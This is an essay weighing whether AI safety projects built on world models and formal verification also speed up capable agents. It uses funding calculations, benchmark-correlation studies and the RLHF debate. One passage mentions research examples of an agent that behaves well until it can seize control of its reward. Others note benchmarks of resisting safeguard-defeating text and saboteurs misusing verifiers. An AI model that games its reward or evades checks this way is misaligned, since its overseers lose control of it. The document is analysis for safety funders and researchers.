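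Hafner published the first Dreamer in 2020, and DreamerV3 and SafeDreamer followed in 2023. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI in May 2024, too late to have influenced any of the three. Researchers were therefore already developing model-based agents, and at least one way of making them safer, before the proposal.

Citations are only a rough guide to what influenced later work. For example, *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both SafeDreamer and DreamerV3, but researchers cite papers as background, as rivals or as things to avoid, so the citations alone don't show that either one shaped the method. A missing citation is also weak evidence that a paper had no influence. An engineer may pick up an idea from a talk or a colleague, and a company that uses ARIA's open-source tools in its training software doesn't have to tell anyone.

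Reused code and model weights are better evidence because they show what a team needed. Judging by that evidence, safety projects have mostly borrowed from agent research. Agent builders have also had little to reuse, because the safety proposals are young and ARIA's toolkit is still in development. If agent builders start using safety tools, the first signs should appear in the software that robotics and AI companies publish, where outsiders can see which tools a training program depends on.

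## What industry would have built anyway

Even if agent builders use tools from safety projects, capable agents may not arrive much sooner, because companies spend heavily on some of the same technology and would probably have built something similar soon afterwards. By this argument from replaceability, a safety project that brings a dangerous ability forward by a week adds only that week of danger.

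The argument only works where companies are pursuing the same ability and are likely to reach it soon. ARIA expected this for many of the abilities its machine-learning team was supposed to develop, and cancelled the award. A rough calculation is possible for world models, because many of the companies building them announce how much they have raised.

### The money going into world models

World Labs, the start-up Fei-Fei Li co-founded, raised $1bn in February 2026. Autodesk, which makes design software, invested $200m of this, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). World Labs (2026) lists storytelling, robotics and scientific discovery among its aims, and its first product, Marble, turns text, images or video into 3D worlds. AMI Labs raised its $1.03bn three weeks after World Labs did, when AMI Labs was less than three months old,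 according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

More funding rounds followed. Odyssey's, reported in June, raised $310m at a valuation of $1.45bn (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). In July, the Shanghai company Psibot, which builds world models for robots, reached a valuation of $1.48bn. Its founder thinks AI for robots is two years from its "GPT-2 moment" (Dina, 2026, *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*). GPT-2 was a 2019 language model that could write passable paragraphs but wasn't much use for work, so even an enthusiast expects the technology to need a few more years.

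Three former Google DeepMind researchers founded the start-up Emulate, and a month later, in September, it was in talks to raise up to $700m. One of the founders, Jack Parker-Holder, was a principal researcher on Genie 3. Emulate and its potential investors had not yet agreed on terms (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

Chip makers are investing too. AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2bn in shares, about eight times what the start-up had raised. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, writes that the purchase should help AMD design chips for new uses of AI, such as robots and self-driving cars. AMD's rival Nvidia has built its own world models and works with Wayve, which builds them for self-driving cars.

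Nvidia has also invested in Reactor, a start-up that makes world models faster and cheaper to run and has raised $74m in total. World models appeal to robotics developers because they can generate a test scene from a prompt, whereas a conventional simulator requires developers to create the 3D objects and set up each scene (Shao, 2026, *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models*). Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the most useful thing world models could offer is a faster and cheaper way to build capable robots, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

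World Labs, AMI, Odyssey and Reactor have together raised about $2.4bn, and Emulate's full round would bring the total to $3.1bn. The companies won't have spent all of this yet, and some of it will pay for games and films. But the total leaves out Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Waymo, which develop world models inside much larger businesses.

### A rough calculation

ARIA's whole Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59m (about $80m, assuming $1.35 to the pound). World Labs and AMI together raised 25 times as much in early 2026.

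Suppose that these two companies would reach some new ability in three years (156 weeks) by spending their $2.03bn, and that ARIA spends its $80m on the same research over the same period. Suppose also that the speed of progress rises with the square root of spending, so a field has to quadruple its budget to move twice as fast. Extra researchers often duplicate one another's work, so some slowdown of this kind is plausible, but the square root is only a convenient guess. The ability then arrives sooner by

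$$156\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+80/2030}}\right) \approx 3 \text{ weeks}.$$

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Ability arrives sooner by |
|---|---|
| None | 3 weeks |
| Twice the money buys twice the speed | 6 weeks |
| Companies spend $3.1bn | 2 weeks |
| Companies spend $10bn | 4 days |
| Only a tenth of ARIA's money goes to the same research | 2 days |
| Ten safety projects the size of ARIA's | 24 weeks |

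The money clearly does not all go to the same research. ARIA has committed £22m, equal to more than a third of the programme's budget, to secure software and hardware. Its toolkit is mostly for writing, combining and checking models, whereas World Labs generates 3D scenes and AMI wants its models to learn from video. Two days is therefore a better estimate than three weeks for the kind of world model these companies are building, and the overlap may be even less than a tenth.

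The last row shows a problem with letting each funder do this calculation alone. Ten funders could each conclude that their own project brings the ability forward by three weeks at most, each approve their project, and together bring the ability forward by more than five months.

The calculation is also a weak defence of AMI, which accounts for half of the $2.03bn. If World Labs would take three years on its own, AMI's money would bring the ability forward by nearly 11 months. The effect would be smaller if AMI's investors would otherwise have backed a rival. Some might have, since Nvidia put money into AMI, World Labs and Reactor, but others may have been investing in LeCun personally.

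LawZero is better compared with language-model companies, because its Predictor would have to learn from much of the same text. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, investors have committed trillions of dollars to the leading developers. If LawZero were training models in the same way, the C$300m from Canada and Germany would be tiny by comparison.

### Machine-checked proofs at AI companies

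No comparable total exists for formal verification, because much of the relevant spending isn't labeled as such. A model that gets better at mathematics and programming usually gets better at writing proofs, and companies have commercial reasons to pay for both skills. ARIA's tens of millions of pounds therefore add very little to the effort that improves proof search, but proportionally much more to work on what to prove and which model of the world to prove it in.

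By autumn 2026, companies were using proof search to verify software. Anthropic and Theorem, for example, used Claude to verify programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes, but even ten-byte inputs have about $10^{24}$ possible values, which would take 38 billion years to try at a million per second.

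EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic took 239 existing tests from 123 libraries and turned the expected result of each into a precise property of the compiled program. The program had to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs covering every input under 64 megabytes, and the small trusted core of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. Claude also patched the bugs it found.

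The whole project took a few weeks, whereas such work had historically required years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). (Smith puts the output at 180 million lines of proof, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says a billion. Either way, no person is going to read it, so a great deal depends on the checker.)

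The proofs also depend on a world model, which describes a RISC-V processor, the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. They cover single-threaded programs. A library that returns the wrong answer could still pass, because the property rules out mainly crashes. Anthropic has published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications it couldn't prove, and has invited others to check them.

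Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a similar result for x86, a type of processor that is more widely used and harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs a particular kind of program. Zellic and its partner V12 combined frontier models with guidance from human experts. Two groups reached very similar results in the same month, so this work would almost certainly have happened without a safety funder.

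In mathematics, a company overtook a public project. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n \quad \text{for any } n > 2.$$

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a multi-year community effort to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete Lean version on 4 September 2026. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

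A month later, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups of related results and that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. OpenAI also released Lean versions of proofs with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so that others can check them by computer.

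For proof search, then, Dalrymple's November 2025 prediction that many of the abilities ARIA wanted would soon arrive anyway came true within a year.

It is much less clear that companies will supply the rest. The Fermat project had a precise statement to prove from the start, and the specifications for the library proofs came from tests programmers had already written. Neither project had to work out what a safe power grid is, or how much risk of a blackout people should accept.

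In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise some of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes fixing bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe specifications are hard, but Donaldson came to a similar view from writing specifications.

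Keles expects companies to increasingly build their technology around parts that a computer can verify. He also reports that the number of verification start-ups has risen sharply and that early ones now earn money by verifying ordinary software. One of them, Harmonic, verifies C programs and hardware designs. If the demand continues, companies will probably get better at specifying software for paying customers. This progress would not cover systems whose operators don't know they need a specification or can't agree on one.

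### Cheap ideas and free tools

In the calculation, ARIA's $80m makes the whole field about 2% faster. A good idea could do that for almost no money. If an idea made everybody's research 10% faster, the ability would come 14 weeks sooner. Some ideas have a larger effect on a particular task. For example, V-JEPA 2 planned each movement of a robot arm 15 times as fast as Cosmos by predicting features instead of pixels. Safety researchers have influenced the field this way before, when their work on learning from human feedback helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

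However, others often have the same idea. If a rival would have found the 10% improvement a year later, publishing it now saves only about five weeks. The timing of the Anthropic and Zellic proofs suggests that a group with a new idea about verification currently has only a short lead, probably because many groups get better models at about the same time and try the obvious next step.

Companies are less likely to come up with an idea on their own if they aren't looking for it. LawZero wants to train a Predictor very differently from how companies train language models. If its method also turned out to make much better planners, LawZero would affect agents far more than one would expect from its budget. The same would be true of ARIA if it developed a mathematical language that made it easy to join thousands of separate models, and agent builders needed such a language but had no plans to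 write one.

Free tools can have a similar effect, because everyone who uses them benefits. The companies' recent proofs relied on their own language models and on proof assistants that academics and volunteers had spent decades improving. In the Fermat project, software confirmed that Claude had proved the right theorem by comparing the statement it proved with the one in Mathlib, a library that Lean's users share.

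A small grant can pay for a useful tool of this kind. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes one from a project funded by Renaissance Philanthropy. Kevin Kappelmann, who works on the project, wrote software that gives AI agents a live view of the proof assistant Isabelle, much like the one a person has while writing a proof. Traytel asked Claude to use it to formalise a new result in financial mathematics, a subject he says he knows very little about. Three weeks later he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines. He mostly told Claude to keep going and occasionally suggested looking in Isabelle's archive before formalising a new concept.

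Nobody ran the same experiment without Kappelmann's tool, so Traytel's success doesn't show how much it helped. The Fermat proof has the same limitation. Claude's agents used a planning tool called Prove2Me, which stores a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can find and reuse it. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens of output, and it's hard to say how many more they would have needed without the tool.

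These cases also suggest that any one tool is fairly replaceable. Claude wrote proofs in Rocq, Lean and Isabelle within a few months. A company that couldn't use ARIA's toolkit would have at least those three alternatives for checking proofs about software. It would have fewer alternatives for combining a differential equation, a random delay and a neural network in one auditable model, so that part of the toolkit is more likely to make a difference to agents that operate machines.

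### Who gets drawn into the field

A safety programme could supply agent builders with more talent than one would expect from its budget, because prestige also affects where people choose to work. When Bengio or LeCun presents world models as a route to safe AI, young researchers who care about safety may train in the subject. Many of the jobs that use those skills are at companies building robots and games.

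Researchers already have plenty of reasons besides safety to work on world models, and safety played no obvious part in the founding of Emulate or Overworld. Emulate's founders left Google DeepMind and were soon discussing a valuation of at least $3bn. Louis Castricato gave up a doctorate at Brown University to start Overworld, which builds video-game worlds, because he felt that fundamental research on language models was over.

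A safety project could also slow agent builders down slightly by hiring an engineer who would otherwise have joined Emulate. Many of the people ARIA funds are mathematicians and specialists in formal methods, who probably wouldn't have been training robots anyway. LawZero is more likely to compete with AI companies for staff, because it needs people who can train large models.

### The benefit shrinks too

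If companies would have built a safety project's technology anyway, the project deserves less credit for it as well as less blame. If ARIA's funding brings a learned world model forward by three weeks, any safety benefits from that model also arrive only three weeks sooner. A funder who argues that companies would have built the model anyway can't also take full credit for those benefits.

The exception is work that companies neglect. Suppose ARIA spends $40m on research it shares with World Labs and AMI, and another $40m on parts that mainly help a checker, such as limits on a model's errors and certified backup controllers. By the same formula, the shared research would arrive a week and a half sooner. If everybody else spends $10m on the checker's parts over three years, those parts would arrive 86 weeks sooner.

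The $10m figure is invented, and a small field might not have enough qualified people to spend another $40m well. But the gap is large enough that even a big error wouldn't close it. If everybody else spent $100m, the checker's parts would still come 24 weeks sooner. A project like this could be a good bet for safety, even though it helps agent builders a little, if somebody goes on to use the checker.

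A funder would still have to find out which parts companies neglect, because a part's usefulness for safety is a poor guide to whether companies will pay for it. Waymo already pays for simulations of unusual traffic, and Reactor expects robot developers to pay for somewhere to test their software. Anthropic, OpenAI and a growing number of start-ups already pay for proof search, which also matters a great deal for safety. Certified backup controllers for power grids have far fewer potential buyers.

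## How to judge whether a project is net positive for safety

A project that fills a gap left by companies can still make the world less safe if its by-products help people build agents more than its main product helps people check them. Researchers have published several tests for weighing these two effects. The long argument over training AI with human feedback shows how hard the tests are to apply to a real case.

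### Safety relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both how much a method improves a safety score, such as how well a system detects unusual inputs, and how much it improves ordinary performance, such as accuracy at recognising images or reward in Atari games. A method that raises only the safety score is the clearest improvement. If both rise, the effect on overall safety is uncertain, because a more capable system can avoid more accidents but also do more damage.

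*SafeDojo* compares two methods with a robot arm trained only on demonstrations. SafeVLA, which uses safety training but no world model, raised the share of tasks completed by about 2 percentage points and the share completed without a collision by 6 points. SafeDojo, which practises inside a world model, raised them by 12 and 14 points. By this test SafeVLA is the purer safety method, although a factory that wants as many safe completions as possible would choose SafeDojo.

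One objection is that researchers can't study some safety problems until AI becomes more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can work on the many neglected problems in the meantime, while everybody else develops the capabilities. This reply fits LeCun's programme quite well. A safety group could test guardrail costs using the code Meta published for V-JEPA 2, without raising a billion dollars to improve the model's predictions. The reply fits rare accidents less well, because many companies have little reason to model them.

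The test's main weakness is that a ratio doesn't show how large the effects are. Suppose one method prevents 100 accidents a year and makes agents slightly more useful, while another prevents one accident a year and leaves their usefulness unchanged. The second has the better ratio, but almost anyone would prefer the first. The test also measures both effects only in the laboratory, so it leaves out what happens when other people adopt the method.

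### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) look instead at when technologies are developed. They start from climate policy, which tries to speed up low-emission technologies. For other risks, they suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it, whether by defending against the harm, making a risky technology safer or replacing it. They later renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

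Suppose agents that could sabotage a power grid will arrive in ten years, and a gatekeeper that can stop them will arrive in twelve. A project that brings the gatekeeper forward by a year and the agents by a month cuts the dangerous period from 24 months to 13. If it instead brings both forward by a year, the period still lasts 24 months but starts a year sooner.

World models complicate this, because a gatekeeper can't check anything without one. If the world model is the last part to be finished, any work on it means the gatekeeper is ready sooner, even if the work isn't specifically about safety. Whether the dangerous agents are also ready sooner depends on whether they need the same model. Research on learned world models could therefore pass this test if the dangerous agents are language models that don't need one, and fail it if they are robots that plan with one.

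Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach depends on foreseeing a technology's effects and influencing when it arrives, and they find both sometimes possible. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is more doubtful that people can foresee the effects. A missile shield, for example, may make a country more willing to strike first, even though it looks defensive. When Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and recommends that several independent groups regularly repeat such assessments. Verifiers are similarly ambiguous because a saboteur could use one to enforce a harmful specification.

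### What safety benchmarks measure

A rising safety score may not show that a project is net positive for safety, because the score may rise simply as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests for this statistically, applying earlier advice from Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also worked on the study. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

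They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the results on every benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard method, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of the 12 results along which the models differed most. The score of model $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,v_j,$$

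where $B_{ij}$ is its rescaled result on benchmark $j$ and $v_j$ is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the larger ones, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The next step was to rank the models by capability and by safety and compare the two orders. With $n$ models and no ties, the rank correlation is

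$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order except that the first two swap places and so do the last two, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is $1 - 24/120$, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. These are some of their results:

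| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
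| GCG | Resists computer-generated text meant to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Some figures are negative because larger models also get worse in some respects.

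The choice of metric can determine whether a project is judged net positive. Calibration, which a gatekeeper with a 1% limit depends on, is an example. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if the events it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. One measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with language models' accuracy, while another common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% because it also rewards confident correct answers. A model that is right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence and a model that is right 60% of the time when it claims 60% are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better.

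Ren and colleagues recommend safety metrics that are independent of capability, but these can be misleading for a guardrail. If 5% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, a Predictor that gives every action a 5% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated but useless, because a 1% limit would block every action and a 10% limit would allow every action. A useful guardrail has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, so it will probably improve as its world model does. A high correlation with capability would then be a sign that the guardrail works.

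*Safetywashing* counts a technique as a success if it makes a safety property improve with scale, and says safety researchers can then move on to something else. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a short companion piece, advises them to work on problems that "aren't solved with scale".

The same method could guide a world-model project. Researchers could train about two dozen world models of different sizes and record how well each predicts ordinary events and how many collisions its guardrail misses. If missed collisions fall as fast as ordinary prediction errors in larger models, robot makers will probably deliver that improvement anyway. If they don't, reducing missed collisions is a good use of the project's money.

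### Later studies of safety scores

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a broader analysis of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with their capability rankings than with their rankings on other tests of the same concept. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score poorly on safety tests that penalise refusing harmless ones.

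Safety may not reduce to a single number, which makes it hard to judge a project by its ratio of safety to capability. A gatekeeper can also make two kinds of mistake, missing a hazard and blocking a harmless action. A project that reports only one kind can improve its score by making more mistakes of the other kind.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an example of this in R-Judge, a benchmark on which a model reads records of agents' actions and picks out the unsafe ones. Answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.69 on the benchmark's headline measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested got. They also found that the link with capability depends on the measure. Models' general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores when safe and unsafe records counted equally, but only 0.16 with how well they recognised the harmless records.

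Small samples were just as misleading. An apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared in a comparison of 18. If a world-model project has only half a dozen models to compare, a correlation among them is weak evidence.

Even a large sample can't reveal dangers that a benchmark doesn't test for. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known, predefined risks. Most rely on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. If a benchmark only counts failures, a robot that scalds a child in one of 100 trials gets the same score as one that scratches a table in one of 100.

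### Human feedback as a precedent

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, as a step towards supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and some people concerned about AI safety came to see the research as a mistake.

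Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers learn more by building a simple solution and finding out where it fails than by speculating about its failures. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use many of the same techniques. As for the downsides, he thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well commercially, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

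Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the debate took place, disagreed strongly. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, blamed ChatGPT for a race between Google and Microsoft, and put the effect at around $10bn of extra investment in AI. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch. Christiano thought the free chat window mattered more than RLHF, and that the public would soon have discovered how good language models had become anyway.

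Christiano saw only a modest difference between an OpenAI model trained on highly rated answers and its successor, which was trained with RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently been trained without RLHF and behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

The disagreement between Christiano and Habryka narrowed once they used the same units. Habryka said his $10bn was a share of some $200bn to $500bn a year, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks and Habryka at 8 to 16 weeks, several times as long but still well under a year.

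Another commenter argued that the research was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they wouldn't. Christiano rejected both claims, because doing something sooner or differently has an effect even if others would have done it eventually, and a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right about the logic, but the benefits are much harder to express in weeks than the harm.

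Christiano had expected the follow-up work on debate to start giving interesting results with models about a hundredth of the size it turned out to need, so the commercial product arrived well before the safety research that was supposed to build on it. Similarly, agents could spend years planning in a broad world model before anyone can certify them.

According to Habryka, RLHF had much of its effect by making an existing model pleasant enough to sell. Measurements of knowledge and reasoning could easily have missed this effect. A reliable guardrail might similarly let companies sell agents they currently consider too risky. More sales of guarded agents could be good for safety, but they would also bring in money to develop the next generation of agents.

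### What to publish

Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes and lets companies adopt a safety method they would never have developed. It also gives the same information to people building agents, and nobody can take it back. Christiano wanted researchers to build small, harmless examples of dangerous behaviour, such as an agent that behaves well until it can seize control of its reward. A commenter objected that the most realistic examples would rely on the same abilities as the future systems they imitate, so building them would advance those abilities.

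Keeping a discovery secret delays rivals only until they make it themselves. Anthropic and Zellic announced similar proofs about compiled programs eight days apart, so secrecy from either would have achieved very little. LawZero's training method is unusual enough that secrecy might delay others for years. But companies can't make their agents safer with a method they never hear about, and a young researcher with nothing to publish may struggle to get the next job.

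A project can release some of its results and restrict others. Desai and colleagues published every model's answers and scores, even though they recognised that people could use flaws in safety benchmarks to argue against safety testing. A robotics group could similarly publish a thousand scenes in which its guardrail failed to detect a person, and keep the weights of its world model private. Robot makers could train on those scenes, but mainly to stop their robots from hitting people. A group working on a power grid would instead need to protect its list of failures, because a saboteur could use it to decide where to start.

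Private weights make it harder to check a developer's claims. Giving a few independent testers access would solve much of this problem, but it would require trusting the testers.

### Six questions for a world-model project

The tests and the RLHF episode suggest six questions to ask before funding a world-model project:

1. **Does the safety case need this component?** If it doesn't, safety researchers can leave it to others, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advise.
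2. **Is the safety-specific part being built and measured?** Otherwise the useful by-product may be all that anyone ever gets.
3. **How general is the model?** A model of one insulin pump helps few agents, while a model of everyday physics helps every robot.
4. **Who can use the output?** A method that only a grid operator can use spreads less than one that anybody can download.
5. **Would it exist anyway?** If so, the project deserves less credit and less blame.
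6. **What result would show that the project had failed?** Without an answer, a team can count any improvement in prediction as progress on safety.

| Question | Guaranteed safe AI | Cancelled award | ARIA toolkit | AMI Labs | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed? | Yes: a verifier can't judge an action without predicting its effects | Partly: gatekeepers need models and proofs, but general-purpose AI can write many of them | Yes for systems that mix physics and software; less so for software alone, which other proof tools cover | Yes: a guardrail cost is only as good as the prediction it scores | Yes: the guardrail works by forecasting harm |
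| Safety part built and measured? | On a small scale, such as certificates in a grid world | No: ARIA planned backup policies and risk limits but funded no team to build them | Partly: ARIA pays attackers to test verified software, but has cut back on physical systems | Not publicly: V-JEPA 2's planner had no guardrail term | Not yet: LawZero has published proofs but no test of a trained Predictor |
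| How general? | Varies: from one medical device to much of the economy | Fairly: the agents were specialised, but the method for making them was general | Mixed: each model is narrow, but the language is meant to cover most systems | Very: it aims to learn how the world works from video | Very: it has to understand whatever the agents it guards can do |
| Who can use it? | Anyone can use the ideas; a certified model mainly helps its owner | Few people: a non-profit board would have reviewed each release | Anyone: the licences allow commercial use | AMI and its customers; Meta's earlier code is public | Undecided: LawZero has no published rules for releasing weights |
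| Exist anyway? | Proof search would; audited models and agreed risk limits mostly wouldn't | Much of it would, which is why ARIA cancelled | Proof checking would; a common modelling language might not | Mostly: several rich companies are building learned world models | Probably not: companies train their models very differently |
| Sign of failure | Ranges wide enough to be true block almost every useful action | Off-the-shelf models do as well as the team's own | Attackers keep getting in through gaps in the specifications | Collisions rise as the planner searches more plans, despite the guardrail | The Predictor underestimates harm more often for plans that a search has selected |

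The toolkit ranks best because its most general benefit to AI companies is better training in writing proofs, which they already get from other sources, and because ARIA is paying people to look for failures in the toolkit. AMI ranks worst because it is building a very general model and has shown no evidence about guardrails. It has many rivals, which limits both the harm it can do and any credit it could claim.

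The cancelled award had the strictest control over its results and a weak answer to the fifth question, so ARIA's decision looks sensible. Scientist AI is the hardest to judge. If companies wouldn't otherwise build anything like it, LawZero is responsible for most of the good and harm that results. A release policy would matter a great deal, and LawZero should have one before it trains a Predictor at the frontier. Among guaranteed safe AI projects, the narrow, audited ones have a much stronger case than an attempt to model human society.

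### Premises that change the answer

Some of these verdicts depend on how soon advanced AI arrives. Suppose a broad world model becomes useful to agent builders after three years, and its certified checker is ready after eight. If dangerous agents arrive in year five, the project will only have helped to build them. If they arrive in year twelve, operators will have had four years to learn to use the checker. People who expect advanced AI soon should therefore favour projects that deliver a safety result early, such as the toolkit's work on secure software, even if a broad world model would eventually do more good.

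The value of these projects also depends on a disputed question, whether developers can make language-model agents safe by improving their training and monitoring. If they can, Scientist AI becomes an additional check on agents that are already fairly safe, and its capability risks are harder to justify. Bengio expects this approach to fail, and if he is right, a trustworthy Predictor would be worth a considerable risk. That failure would strengthen the case for AMI less. A Predictor can check the language-model agents that companies already sell, but LeCun's guardrails work only in agents with his architecture, so companies would have to switch to it before AMI could help.

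LeCun thinks powerful agents will need world models because he considers language models a dead end. If he is right, the safety of his own programme matters more, because AMI is speeding up the main route to powerful agents before anyone has shown in public that the guardrails work. If he is wrong, AMI will mostly speed up robots, and both the danger and the possible benefit to safety are much smaller.

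## Whether funders and field surveys should count this as safety work

Some funders give only to AI safety, researchers use surveys of the field to decide what to work on, and governments compare spending on safety with spending on capability. All of them have to decide which projects count as AI safety work. They can't decide this only by whether a project makes the world safer, because a better fire alarm does that without being AI safety work, and a sincere attempt at AI safety can fail.

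### How existing counts draw the line

For Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, researchers sorted about 800 links, mostly to papers and blog posts, into some 70 research agendas. They counted technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI both qualify, under the heading "safety by construction". The third agenda under that heading is the work of Steven Byrnes, LeCun's critic. These are some of Arb's staffing estimates:

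| Agenda | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Improving models' behaviour with ordinary training methods | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Byrnes's work on brain-like AI | 1–5 |

The estimates are very rough. Arb spent about two hours on each entry, and the top of the range for guaranteed safe AI is ten times the bottom. LawZero alone now has about 15 researchers, which is above the range for Scientist AI. Adding up the rows could also count some people twice, because the same person can appear under several agendas. For example, Alessandro Abate, who helped turn value functions into proof certificates, is listed under both guaranteed safe AI and reinforcement learning safety.

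Arb lists LeCun's programme as "Half of FAIR [Meta's research laboratory] including JEPA" under "Graveyard", a list of work it knows to be inactive. But JEPA was still active, since V-JEPA 2 came out in 2025 and AMI raised its billion dollars the following March. The listing suggests that Arb once considered the programme a safety agenda, or close to one, but the entry includes no reasons.

This survey counts work as safety even if it is also useful for capability. The largest agenda in the table is work that AI companies do anyway to make their products behave. In another agenda, about 15 people look for "negative alignment taxes", which are methods that improve alignment and capability together. Arb leaves out societal resilience, secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, but calls them relevant to the overall risk. The line between included and omitted work is also blurred, because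 two of the five outputs under guaranteed safe AI are about writing verified software, which ARIA now funds for cybersecurity.

Counts of AI safety papers depend on the words the papers use. Arb collected every preprint that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. A search for "alignment" also turned up papers on indexing sequences, which were easy to discard. Relevant papers that a search misses are harder to notice. If a control engineer certifies a neural network that runs a power station and never writes "AI safety", the paper may not be counted. Broader counts put AI safety at about 3.3% of AI papers in 2023, but some researchers think most of those papers do little to solve the alignment problem.

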